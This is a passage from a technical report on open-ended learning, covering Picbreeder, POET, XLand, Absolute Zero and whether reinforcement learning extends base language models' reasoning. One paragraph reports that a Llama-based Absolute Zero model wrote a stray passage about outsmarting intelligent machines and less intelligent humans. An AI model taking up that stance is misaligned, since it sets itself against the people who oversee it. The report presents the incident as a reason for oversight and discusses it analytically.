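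This intermediate result suggests that networks can avoid the worst disorder without human visitors, but it doesn't show that open-ended search is responsible. The new skull was a different and cruder picture, and its network had grown by the same evolutionary algorithm as the original. The skull came from a small Gemini model that tended to fill its collections with abstract patterns, so good taste doesn't obviously explain the network's order. The way the network grew may have mattered more.

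The replication also involved human concepts and a target. Vision-language models learn from pictures and descriptions that people made, and the model had instructions to evolve images resembling familiar real-world objects, which is a loose target.

### Orderly networks from gradient descent

Gradient descent with a fixed target can produce a partly orderly network, which is some evidence that open-ended search isn't necessary for order. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the evolved network's distinctive wiring, gave the remaining weights random values, and trained them to reproduce the picture. With suitable settings, many hidden units became symmetrical, although the network never matched the original.

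They also started from a densely connected network and repeatedly removed units that nearly duplicated others in the same layer, retraining after each round. This cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and left it visibly more orderly. To score the results, they nudged each remaining weight and used a vision-language model to check whether the picture still showed the same object. Three standard ways of removing weights scored zero on the skull, the butterfly and the apple, while theirs scored above zero on each of them. The best number of layers differed from picture to picture.

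The scoring method is flawed because it would pass a weight that does almost nothing. Nudging such a weight would not change the skull, so no one could use it to open the mouth. Still, the experiments give good reason to think that some of Picbreeder's advantage came from its wiring, which is part of the family, and not only from the lack of a target.

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, kept the design and changed the loss. Lehman and Stanley, who also worked on the skull comparison, belong to this team. They trained a network to draw the Picbreeder butterfly alongside a second network, which compresses the pattern of each hidden unit into two numbers and then tries to rebuild it. A regular pattern survives this better than a messy one. The drawing network had to lower the sum

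error in the butterfly + λ × error in rebuilding the hidden patterns,

where λ started at zero and rose to 0.1, so that the network could begin to learn the picture before the pressure for regularity became strong. The second network learned only from the quarter of each pattern that it already rebuilt best. Otherwise it might have adapted to the mess instead of discouraging it.

The resulting network drew nearly the same butterfly as an ordinarily trained one, but its hidden patterns were more regular. Kumar and colleagues had suggested that an open-ended search might be necessary, but Sheppard and colleagues conclude that it may not be. The result depends on judging the patterns by eye, however, and regular patterns are not necessarily well separated. Kumar and colleagues had warned that the most compressed description of a skull might leave out a separate control for the jaw.

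This training was not entirely closed either. The picture stayed fixed, but the second network kept learning, so the score for the hidden patterns changed during training. The researchers also used the loss to build in a preference for regularity that they took from Picbreeder, where people had supplied it by choosing pictures.

### Evidence from larger models

Sheppard and colleagues also tested their method on a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, using division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around at 97 as hours do at 12. With an ordinary penalty on large weights, one network learned its training examples in fewer than 1,000 steps but needed about 79,000 to solve problems it had not seen. During that delay, regular patterns gradually formed in its hidden units. Adding the second network reduced the number of steps by a factor of about 12 in the median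 case, not counting the work of training the second network.

The ordinary run matters as much as the faster one because gradient descent on a fixed set of examples eventually found regular patterns without a second network or open-ended search. But arithmetic of this kind has a compact rule that covers every case, unlike most of what language models learn from text.

Evidence about large language models is mostly indirect. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but gave 10 as the total for three chickens, two ducks and four geese every time. They take this as a sign that it had separate procedures for adding different things. GPT-4 added both correctly, but it may have acquired either one general procedure or more procedures that cover more cases. Its answers can't show which, just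 as looking at the two skulls can't show which one people bred. Kumar and colleagues also cite studies of networks' internal workings in which a model plays Othello or does arithmetic using a collection of narrow rules of thumb. These studies are better evidence for the hypothesis, but they don't show how common fracture is in current models, or whether a different kind of training would remove it.

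### Concepts that goals could use

None of these networks has a goal. A skull network turns positions into colours and takes no actions. The Picbreeder results are evidence about reusable concepts that a system could use to build goals, not about goals themselves.

Reusable concepts could still considerably affect which goals a system can form and achieve. If a drawing program could adjust the weights of the evolved skull network, it could aim for a skull with a wider mouth and get there by changing one weight. Some setting of the trained network's weights would draw the same skull, but the program would have to change many weights together to find it. Similarly, DreamCoder could express its long programs before it built its library, but the library made them much easier to find.

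Lehman and Stanley tested a related advantage, whether unified networks forget less when they learn something new. They repeatedly trained networks to change part of a pattern and then change it back, and measured the damage to the part that was never trained on. Unified networks suffered substantially less damage than fractured ones, provided that the changes fitted the way the network was organised. New networks trained to imitate the unified networks' hidden patterns also forgot less, so the benefit seems to come from the organisation rather than from its evolutionary history. These were small networks, some of them hand-built, and nobody yet knows how far the result extends.

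Picbreeder did give rise to new goals, but they were its visitors' goals. Someone breeding a picture of an egg might notice a teapot among the mutants and decide to breed a better teapot. The visitor might never have thought of that goal without seeing the picture, but already knew what a teapot was before visiting the site.

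## Systems that generate their own training environments

Picbreeder's visitors found new things to aim for because each choice changed what they saw next. A learning program is in a similar position if its training tasks depend on what it has already learned. Premise 1, that training picks a function by its score on fixed data, is false of any system that makes up new tasks as it learns. Such a system does curriculum generation, which means automatically creating new training tasks suited to what the learner can currently do. Its data are open, but the learner may still only be pursuing an old goal in new settings.

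### Breeding obstacle courses

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, describe a program that invents obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker while it trains walkers to cross them. A course is a landscape seen from the side, with stumps, gaps, stairs and rough ground. A short list of numbers describes it, such as the smallest and largest gap width. Each walker has a small neural network that receives 24 readings, including ten distances to the ground and obstacles, and controls the motors in the hips and knees. On each step of the simulation, the walker earns

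130 × distance moved forward − 5 × change in the body's angle − 0.00035 × motor effort.

A walker that falls loses 100 points, and the attempt ends. A walker solves a course if it reaches the far end with a score of at least 230.

POET starts with one flat course and one walker with random weights. It then repeats four steps:

1. **Mutate.** When a walker scores at least 200 on its course, that course can have offspring. POET copies the course's numbers and changes some of them, for example by widening the gaps.
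2. **Filter.** POET tests each new course and keeps it only if the walker that starts on it scores between 50 and 300, so that the course is neither too hard nor too easy. It gives priority to courses unlike those it has already made. When there are more than 20 active courses, the oldest drop out.
3. **Optimise.** Every course has its own walker. POET makes 512 slightly altered copies of the walker's weights, scores them all, and moves the weights towards the copies that did well.
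4. **Transfer.** From time to time, POET tries the walkers from other courses on each course. If one of them beats the resident walker, a copy of it takes over.

One run shows why transfer matters. A walker on flat ground learned to shuffle forward without fully standing up. POET then created a child course with small stumps, where the same shuffle made the walker stumble. Over several hundred rounds, the walker on the child course learned to stand and jump. POET copied it back to the flat course, where it developed a faster gait and eventually scored 349. When Wang and colleagues trained the original walker on flat ground for 3,000 rounds without transfer, it reached only 309.

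### Direct training on the hardest courses

To find out whether POET's detours were necessary, Wang and colleagues trained new walkers from scratch on hard courses that POET had created and solved. They used the same optimiser for up to 16,000 steps and made five attempts at each course. The best scores were 17.9 on a course with wide gaps, 39.6 on rough hills and 13.6 on tall stumps, all far below the 230 needed for success. The walkers learned to move forward until they met a serious obstacle and then stand still until time ran out. A walker loses almost no points by standing still, whereas a clumsy jump usually ends in a fall, which loses 100 points. Small changes towards jumping therefore tend to lower the score, even though a good jump would raise it.

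A gradual approach did better. Wang and colleagues started walkers on flat ground and enlarged the obstacles bit by bit until they matched the target course. This often worked for the easiest of three difficulty classes but fell well short on the harder two. When the researchers switched off transfer, POET solved no courses in the hardest class.

These comparisons favour POET in one respect, because it had already solved the target courses. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET can't guarantee a solution to a course chosen in advance, so both methods might fail on a hard one. The gradual approach also received only as much training as POET had spent on the line of courses leading to the target, not counting what POET spent exploring other branches. The results are therefore good evidence that a branching search finds skills that direct training misses, but weaker evidence that it solves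 any particular problem efficiently.

The walkers' networks had the same design in every version, so they could always have had the weights needed to jump a wide gap. Changing the walkers' experience allowed training to reach those weights.

POET rewarded every walker on every course for moving forward, so it produced new skills rather than new goals. It isn't clear that the walkers have a goal at all, since a network can move forward and react to obstacles without representing the end of the course. Wang and colleagues write that the reward would ultimately have to change as well for a process to be truly open-ended. They suggest that POET could mutate the reward along with the course, but leave this to future work.

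### Courses without a fixed list of obstacles

POET would also eventually run out of new courses, because it could vary only a few kinds of obstacle, each with a maximum size. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced the list of numbers with a small neural network of the kind that draws Picbreeder's pictures. The network takes a horizontal position and outputs the height of the ground there. It starts by producing flat or sloping ground, then grows by mutation, as Picbreeder's networks do, and adds finer detail. In principle, such networks can describe any landscape.

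The old program had judged how new a course was by comparing its numbers with those of earlier courses, which no longer made sense. The new one compares how courses rank the walkers. Suppose that three walkers get these scores:

| Course | Walker A | Walker B | Walker C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground | 290 | 260 | 180 |
| Gentle slope | 220 | 200 | 120 |
| Stumps | 60 | 110 | 240 |

Walker C keeps one leg raised, which wastes energy on the flat but helps it step over stumps. The program first clips very high and very low scores, because a walker that has mastered a course or failed it completely provides little information about what the course demands. It then replaces the scores with ranks, from −0.5 for the worst walker to 0.5 for the best. Flat ground and the slope both give (0.5, 0, −0.5), so the distance between them is zero, and the slope doesn't count as a new kind of challenge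 even though it is harder. Stumps give (−0.5, 0, 0.5), at a distance of √2 (about 1.41) from the other two.

With this method, the standard for a worthwhile course changes as the walkers change, since a course that stands out among the current walkers might not stand out among later ones. The measure of success for courses is therefore open, but the walkers still earn points for moving forward.

Wang and colleagues also measured whether a run was still producing anything new by counting the courses that met two conditions. When a course appeared, it had to be neither too easy nor too hard, judged against every walker the run had produced so far. This excluded courses that existing walkers could already handle. Some walker also had to solve the course eventually, which excluded impossible ones.

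In the original POET, this count rose quickly, then levelled off after about 20,000 rounds. In the enhanced version, it was still rising when the runs ended at 60,000 rounds, though slightly more slowly after 30,000. Each of these runs took about 12 days on 750 processor cores. Wang and colleagues attribute the slowdown to harder courses, which take longer to solve before new courses can be generated from them. They expect the count to level off eventually, because this body can physically cross only so many kinds of ground.

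The two versions differ in their methods as well as in how they describe courses, so comparing them doesn't isolate the cause of the original's plateau. But Wang and colleagues' explanation, that the old courses ran out of variety, is plausible. A rising count may also reflect only a fairly narrow kind of novelty, since an endless supply of differently shaped bumps would keep the count rising.

The enhanced version also passed a harder test against direct training. From each of five runs, the researchers took the early, middle and late course on which walkers had at first done worst. They trained walkers directly on these courses with POET's own optimiser and with PPO, a standard gradient-based method for reinforcement learning, and neither method solved any of the late courses. They also tried raising the ground from flat to its full height in steps of 2%, which did much worse than POET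 on the middle and late courses. PPO's failure makes it less likely that POET's advantage came from comparing it with a single weak optimiser.

### Goals built from a fixed vocabulary

Tasks in XLand, a set of simulated three-dimensional worlds made by DeepMind, differ in both the agent's goal and its surroundings. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) trained agents there on games for up to three players, who can carry objects and help or obstruct one another. Each agent sees the world in first person and receives a description of its own goal, but not of the other players' goals.

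The goals consist of predicates, which are statements that are true or false at a given moment. Each predicate describes one thing as being, or not being, near, on, seeing or holding another, where the things are players, floors, and objects in three colours and four shapes. Examples are "I am holding a purple sphere" and "the yellow pyramid is near the black cube". A goal joins predicates with "and" and "or". In hide and seek, one player's goal is "I see my opponent" and the other's is "my opponent does not see me". A game lasts 900 steps, and an agent earns one point for each step on which its goal is true.

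XLand has about 200 predicates. A goal in its test games can have up to three alternatives, each with up to three predicates. Three predicates can be chosen from 200 in 1,313,400 ways, so there are about 2 × 10¹⁸ ways to fill three such alternatives, more than an agent could ever try, though many of these amount to the same goal.

XLand's vocabulary is nevertheless closed, like that of the toy learner with "red", "round" and "left". No combination of its predicates means "hold the heaviest object", because none of them concerns weight. A goal also cannot require the agent to visit the red floor before the blue one, because the reward depends only on the current state of the world.

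Stooke and colleagues report that training agents on a fixed mixture of tasks did not work. Instead, they used a program that generated tasks based on how well the agents were doing and kept changing the mixture so that the agents continued to improve. They trained several generations of agents, each of which began by imitating agents from the previous generation and then played against earlier agents.

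Some games allow far more points than others, so to measure progress, Stooke and colleagues divided an agent's score in each game by the best score that any mixture of the agents trained so far could achieve. If that best score is 400 points, an agent that earns 200 has a relative score of 0.5. If better agents later raise the best score to 500, the same 200 points give a relative score of only 0.4. The researchers then compared agents on the lower half of their relative scores, from the worst game up to the median. They counted one agent as better than another only if it did at least as well at every percentile in that range and strictly better at one or more. An agent that excels at a few games and fails at most of them therefore gets no credit for its best results. The standard for comparing agents rises during training, but what counts as winning a particular game stays the same.

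For the final test, Stooke and colleagues combined 1,678 pairs of worlds and games with seven kinds of fellow player to make 11,746 tasks. They also wrote 42 tasks by hand, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag, and kept them out of training. The agent earned some reward on every test task that people could solve. This breadth is impressive, but the bar is low, because an agent earns some reward if its goal is true for one step out of 900. Stooke and colleagues describe its behaviour as generally useful rather than the best for any particular task.

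The XLand agent has a much better claim to have goals than POET's walkers do. It receives a description of a state, and when it doesn't know how to reach that state, it tries things until it recognises that it has succeeded. It has to recognise success itself because its inputs don't include the reward. It can also use the same description to guide its behaviour in worlds it has never seen.

The goals of the test games were new to the agent only in the sense that "reach the red round thing" might be new to the toy learner. They recombine predicates that people supplied, and the agent gets them from the program that generates the games. The agent may also have just one lasting aim, to make whatever description it receives come true. If so, a new description changes its target but not that aim.

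### Tasks written as code

A programming language can describe far more tasks than a list of obstacles or predicates. OMNI-EPIC (2024) trains agents in environments written as code. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) mentions it as a case in which language models select tasks for how interesting they are. Code can define a test for success as easily as it can define a landscape, so this format does not tie a learner to one goal, whereas POET's does. However, the language model's judgments of what is interesting come from text that people wrote, as they did when such models replaced Picbreeder's visitors.

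Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, removed the separate agent and had one language model both write the tasks and solve them. Every task involves a short Python program, an input and the output that the program produces from it. The model sees part of this and has to work out the rest. Take a program that doubles a number and adds one:

- **Deduction:** given the program and the input 3, predict the output, 7.
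- **Abduction:** given the program and the output 7, find an input that produces it.
- **Induction:** given pairs such as (1, 3) and (2, 5), along with a short description, write a program that also works on pairs kept hidden.

The proposer, which is the model in its task-writing role, sees some of its earlier tasks and has instructions to write something different. A computer then runs the proposed program. It rejects programs that crash, use certain risky software packages or give different outputs on two runs. The solver, the same model in its other role, attempts each task that passes and earns 1 for a correct answer. If *p* is the proportion of attempts that succeed, the proposer earns

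- 0, if *p* is 0 or 1
- 1 − *p*, otherwise.

This reward resembles POET's rule that a course should be neither too hard nor too easy. Zhao and colleagues say the reward is highest for moderately difficult tasks, but under their formula it is highest for tasks that the solver rarely solves. If the solver makes eight attempts at each task, the proposer receives 0.875 for a task solved once and 0.5 for a task solved four times.

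The researchers supplied only one example at the start, a program that returns its input unchanged. After training, a seven-billion-parameter coding model improved its average score from 23.9 to 39.1 on six mathematics benchmarks and from 56.6 to 61.6 on three coding benchmarks. Its overall average beat the best comparable model trained on problems written by people by 1.8 points. The mathematics result is more surprising because all of the model's practice tasks were about code.

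Zhao and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered, this time using a general-purpose model of the same size:

| Version | Coding | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Deduction tasks only | 54.6 | 32.0 | 43.3 |
| No earlier tasks shown to the proposer | 54.4 | 33.1 | 43.8 |
| Only the solver trained | 54.8 | 36.0 | 45.4 |
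| Full system | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |

Training the model to propose better tasks added only 1.4 of the 7 points gained in the overall score. The model gained the other 5.6 with an untrained proposer, which suggests that most of the useful variety came from what it had learned about programs earlier. "Zero data" in the paper's title means that the researchers supplied no practice problems, but the base model had already trained on a vast amount of human text and code. Larger models gained more from the method, with average improvements of 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points for coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Whether this kind of training can take a model beyond what its base model could already do is a separate question.

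In Zhao and colleagues' system, the learner poses its own problems, but the researchers chose the three kinds of task, the rule that rewards the proposer and the test of a correct answer, and none of these changed during training. Their statement that no outside supervisor defines the learner's tasks and goals in advance is therefore true only of the individual problems. They suggest that a future version might learn how to turn its proposals into tasks, a step that is now fixed. A reliable test of success would still be hard to replace, because running a program shows whether an answer is right but not whether the problem was worth posing.

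In its reasoning, one version of the system, built on a Llama model, produced a stray passage about outsmarting intelligent machines and less intelligent humans. Zhao and colleagues treat this as a reason for oversight. The passage alone is poor evidence of a new goal, because a goal would have to guide the model's behavior across different situations, and the paper doesn't report such a pattern.

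### Novelty that an observer can learn from

Researchers have made claims about open-ended learning for POET, XLand and Absolute Zero, and a definition from Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind could be used to test such claims. They imagine a system that produces a series of artifacts, such as pictures, obstacle courses or successive versions of an agent. An observer watches and tries to predict later artifacts. Let ℓ(*t*, *T*) be the observer's error in predicting artifact number *T* after seeing the first *t*, and let E stand for the average over any randomness. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions.

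- **Novelty:** for every *t* and every *T* > *t*, there is a later *T*′ > *T* such that E[ℓ(*t*, *T*′)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].
- **Learnability:** whenever *t* < *t*′ < *T*, E[ℓ(*t*′, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].

Novelty means that, however much of the series the observer has seen, there is always an artifact further ahead that is harder to predict. Learnability means that seeing more of the series always makes any given later artifact easier to predict.

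Hughes and colleagues show why both conditions are necessary with two examples of a television that is not open-ended. In the first, the television shows only random static, and the observer soon learns the static's overall pattern and has nothing more to learn. In the second, someone keeps switching the television to arbitrary new kinds of static. Each switch surprises the observer, but past channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

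A claim that a system is open-ended means little without a specified observer. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a system that designs aircraft. A mouse could not learn from the designs, an engineering student could, and an alien with vast knowledge of aircraft might find nothing new in them. The definition can also be satisfied too easily. Suppose a machine prints 1, 2, 3 and so on, and an observer always guesses that later numbers will equal the last one printed. After *t* numbers, the observer's error in predicting the *T*th is *T* − *t*, which grows for numbers further ahead and shrinks as the observer sees more. Both conditions hold, so the machine is open-ended for this observer, though not for one who spots the rule.

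Hughes and colleagues mostly have human observers in mind, and they allow a system to be open-ended for a limited time. They count POET as open-ended until it runs out of new terrain. They say much the same of AdA, a 2023 DeepMind agent trained in a successor to XLand with 25 billion task variants. AdA's novelty began to level off after about a month of training. They attribute both limits to the limited range of environments, and AdA's also to the size of its network.

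"Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence" (Hughes et al., 2024) concluded that foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and include language models, were not open-ended because they typically train on a fixed dataset. Since the model was able to learn the patterns in that dataset, an observer could learn them too, and would eventually find nothing new in what the model produces.

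This conclusion applies only to an observer who can model the whole training dataset, which no human can do. Hughes and colleagues accept that on a broad enough subject, a foundation model may seem open-ended to people, because they forget some of what they have seen. They think its limits appear on narrower problems, such as those that require planning. They also make two exceptions. First, developers retrain models on new data, including the models' own conversations, so the dataset isn't fixed over the long run. Second, a model's output depends on the text it is given, so a larger system could keep feeding it new material and use an outside test to select what is valid.

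Absolute Zero appeared a year later and fits these exceptions well. The model's training tasks change with its abilities, and running the code provides the outside test. The argument from fixed data therefore no longer applies to this stage of training, though it still applies to the base model it starts from. Unlike the gaps in POET, Python programs also have no maximum size.

But refuting an argument against open-endedness does not provide evidence for it. Zhao and colleagues measured benchmark scores, not whether the tasks kept surprising an observer who had studied the earlier ones. On tests similar to its practice tasks, the smallest of their coding models seemed to level off after about 200 training steps, while the larger two were still improving. A count like the one in Enhanced POET, continued for much longer, would be more informative than these scores.

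A system could meet the definition of open-endedness forever without ever acquiring a new goal. AlphaGo, Hughes and colleagues' first example of an open-ended system, kept finding surprising strategies, as its successor AlphaZero did, but its aim was always to win. Conversely, the agent that came to value relief from thirst acquired that drive through a search of a short, fixed list.

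## Reinforcement learning on language models: beyond the base model?

A model that writes its own practice problems still starts from a base model trained on a fixed collection of text. A defender of premise 2 could therefore say that later training only brings out what the base model already learned from that text. Researchers have been testing a very similar claim since 2025, mostly on mathematics problems, and still disagree about it.

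### How rewards change a model

Most of these experiments use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and a program gives it a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model learns only from its own attempts, not from anyone else's solutions.

GRPO, the method in most of the studies below, has the model make a group of attempts at each problem and computes an advantage for each attempt:

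advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one attempt in four is right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The right attempt then has an advantage of about 1.73, and each wrong attempt has an advantage of about −0.58.

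If all four attempts fail, every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing about that problem from the rewards, as Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. It therefore learns least from the hardest problems, even though it has the most to learn from them. For example, a model that solves a problem 2% of the time will fail all eight attempts in a group of eight about 85% of the time (0.98⁸ ≈ 0.85), so it will learn from that problem only occasionally.

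### Measuring what a model can reach

A trained model usually beats its base model when each gets one attempt per problem. This doesn't show that training added an ability, because the base model may be able to solve the same problems but do so unreliably. Researchers therefore use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is right. If each sample is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

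pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

A success rate of 2% per sample gives about 73% at k = 64. For a whole test, researchers average pass@k over the problems, and the model that is better at k = 1 can then be worse at k = 64. Take a test with two problems:

| | Problem A, one sample | Problem B, one sample | Average pass@1 | Average pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 2% | 11% | 86% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

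After training, this model succeeds about four times as often on a single attempt, but it can no longer solve problem B. Researchers call this pattern sharpening, because the model has concentrated its probability on solutions it could already find. If pass@k also rises at large k, they call it expansion.

The measure is inherently limited because a language model gives some probability to every possible text, so a base model could already write a correct proof of any theorem. Yue, Chen and colleagues acknowledge in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) that even random typing would reach the right solution after an astronomical number of attempts. Qu adds in *Primitives and Paths* (2026) that a finite number of samples cannot distinguish a solution with zero probability from a very improbable one. In this report's terms, the dispute is about what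 is reachable, and "beyond the base model" always means beyond what the base model finds in some stated number of samples.

### Three conditions for improving without outside help

Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, a position paper from Google DeepMind, argues that a system can improve far beyond its initial data even if it is closed, by which he means that no new information enters from outside. He gives three conditions:

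- **Feedback:** the system's internal score must be informative enough, and must stay aligned with what an outside observer wants from it.
- **Coverage:** the agent's experience must be broad enough, which requires it to keep exploring.
- **Capacity:** the agent must have enough memory and computing power.

Schaul's example is an agent that writes mathematical proofs inside a closed system. A program checks each proof, and the agent can add lemmas to a growing collection. He imagines that it might eventually prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers. The bound on a closed system's information does not rule this out, for the same reason that it did not stop AlphaZero from finding unfamiliar ways to win.

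A program that checks answers provides fairly good feedback, though a model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. Coverage is harder to ensure. Schaul points out that a score that always ranks good behaviour above bad doesn't guarantee that the agent will ever find the good behaviour. GRPO rewards only the model's own attempts, which come from the base model at the start of training. The experiments can therefore be read as tests of whether those attempts provide enough coverage.

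### Evidence that the base model sets the limit

Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems when k, the number of attempts allowed per problem, was small, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more than its trained counterpart at k = 128. Yue and colleagues also found that the base models were already fairly likely to write the solutions the trained models produced.

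Lucky guesses could explain some of the base models' success in mathematics, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the base model had valid reasoning for 24 of 25 problems and the trained model for 23. On AIME, an American competition for school students, the base model had valid reasoning for five of six and the trained model for four. The samples are small, but guessing is even less likely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass a whole set of tests.

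In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) found 29 GSM8K problems that a small base model got wrong when it always chose the most likely next word, but got right after reinforcement learning. They then drew 64 samples from the base model for each problem. It solved 78% of the problems within 8 samples and all 29 within 64.

This shows that training made the model more reliable on those 29 problems, but it is a weak test of the limit. A single sample from the base model was already right 23.5% of the time, so nobody would expect training to reveal a new ability on these problems.

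Du and colleagues provide more informative evidence from the internal activity of another small model. They identified the features that reinforcement learning had strengthened, which mostly concerned layout, such as breaks between steps and the markers around an answer. When they strengthened these features in the model from before this training, the proportion of its answers that were both correct and properly presented rose from 5% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% for the trained model. Accuracy changed much less when they ignored presentation, so much of the apparent gain came from putting answers where the checking program could find them. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) similarly concludes that reinforcement learning changes a model's output without reshaping its internal representations of arithmetic errors.

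But Du and colleagues also restarted training after it seemed to have levelled off. Accuracy (ignoring presentation) rose from 30% to 40.8% over the next 2,000 steps, so their short run had understated what longer training could do.

### Problems that the base model failed 1,024 times

*ProRL* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that reinforcement learning can extend the range of problems a model can solve if training continues long enough. In *MATH-Beyond*, Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) tested two of the ProRL models, along with several others. They collected school-level mathematics problems that base models had failed to solve in 1,024 attempts each. To exclude problems with wrong answer keys, they kept only those whose answers a stronger model had confirmed. They then gave each trained model 1,024 attempts at the problems its own base model had failed, and called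 the share it solved its expansion rate.

| Trained model | Method | Problems the base model failed | Expansion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, first version | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 7.8% |
| ProRL, second version | Longer reinforcement learning | 115 | 9.6% |
| DeepScaleR | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 5.2% |
| Skywork-OR1 | Reinforcement learning | 99 | 21.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | Distillation | 112 | 58.9% |
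| Qwen3-8B | Distillation | 116 | 66.4% |

Some of the smaller rates may be partly due to luck. If a base model has a 1 in 1,024 chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it will fail 1,024 times in a row about 37% of the time. It would then have a 63% chance of solving the problem in another 1,024 attempts, without further training. Running each base model again on the problems it failed would show how much of the expansion is due to luck.

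Skywork-OR1's rate is harder to dismiss. Its training included measures that probably made the model explore more, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest this may explain its better result.

The distilled models, which learned from a stronger model's worked solutions, solved most of the problems their base models had failed to solve. The comparison is imperfect because the models and their training differed in other ways, but it suggests that base models can learn to solve many of these problems and that reinforcement learning often fails to find the solutions. In Schaul's terms, the models had enough capacity but too little coverage. The problems were not especially difficult for people, with a median difficulty rating of 4 out of 10.

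### Experiments with known training data

Most language models are trained on vast and often secret collections of text, so researchers cannot easily tell whether a solution was already in the training data. To avoid this problem, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on program-generated arithmetic word problems. They measured a problem's difficulty by the number of operations it needed, and counted a solution as correct only if the answer and every step were right.

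The base model learned from problems with two to ten operations. Zhang and colleagues then trained it with reinforcement learning on problems of varying difficulty. Training on problems in the original range sharpened the model, improving pass@1 but never pass@128. When they trained on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could sometimes solve, pass@128 rose on those problems and on harder ones with up to 20 operations. The largest improvement was 42%.

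They conclude that reinforcement learning produces real gains when the base model's earlier training has left room for improvement on the task and the practice problems are difficult for the model but within its reach. This explains much of the disagreement, since Yue and colleagues tested ordinary mathematics and programming, which are already common in base models' training data.

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied how often the base model had seen a particular setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. Its examples from the rarer setting all had two operations. When these made up 0.1% or less of its training data, reinforcement learning did not carry its skills over to that setting, but at 1% the model learned to solve problems there with as many as 20 operations. The data therefore limited later learning, but the model could still learn things the data did not contain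 by combining longer reasoning from one setting with a few simple examples from the other.

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, asked whether sharpening comes from reinforcement learning itself or from the supervised fine-tuning that usually precedes it, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions. They saved copies of a one-billion-parameter model during pre-training. They trained some copies directly with reinforcement learning and fine-tuned the others before doing the same.

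On school word problems, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 from about 2% to 18% in a model checkpoint trained on only 4 billion of its eventual 50 billion tokens (pieces of text). Reinforcement learning also raised pass@32 when applied directly after pretraining, but after supervised fine-tuning it raised pass@1 and slightly lowered pass@32. Bansal and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning had already trained the model on solutions to the practice questions, so reinforcement learning did less to push it toward other solutions.

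The result makes it less likely that reinforcement learning always narrows what a model can do, but 32 samples are too few to establish that it expands what a model can do. A solution that appears in 0.5% of samples will turn up within 32 attempts only about 15% of the time. If training raised its frequency to 10%, pass@32 would rise to about 97%, even though the base model could already find the solution with a few hundred attempts. Yue and colleagues' base models often needed that many to catch up with the trained models. Direct reinforcement learning was also less effective on harder problems, where adding mathematical text to the model's original training helped more than using a model four times the size.

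### What the base model has to supply

Qu (2026) argues that whether reinforcement learning creates abilities depends on what the base model can already do. She distinguishes base models that can produce whole solutions, at least occasionally, from those that can only carry out each of the steps.

To separate these, Qu used two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the result. Applied in that order, they turn 48213 into 82134 and then into 12134. She taught three small models to perform each operation almost perfectly by itself, but never showed them how to combine the two. None solved any of the 150 test problems that required both, even with 64 attempts at each.

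After the same reinforcement learning, two of the models still solved none of the problems. The third, Gemma, raised its single-attempt success rate from 0% to 47.6%. Qu found in its training records that it had occasionally solved 6 of the 2,000 practice problems before reinforcement learning began, so there were some successes to reinforce. After she showed the other two models 100 examples of combined operations, they occasionally succeeded, and reinforcement learning then improved them substantially.

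We can't learn much about how large models do mathematics from toy models with two operations. But the experiment shows that reinforcement learning can fail to find a combination of primitives even when the model has all of them. It also shows that a model may need very little initial success for learning to start. A test of the base model could easily miss six solved problems in 2,000, and training would then seem to have created the skill from nothing.

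If a base model never solves a problem, worked solutions from outside can give it a starting point. In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues found problems that their model solved rarely or not at all in 256 attempts, and trained it on a teacher's solutions to about 20 of them. They then applied reinforcement learning to a wider set of problems. Averaged over five models, pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. This is good evidence that training can extend the range of problems a model can solve, but it doesn't show that a model can do this unaided, because the teacher's solutions brought in new information.

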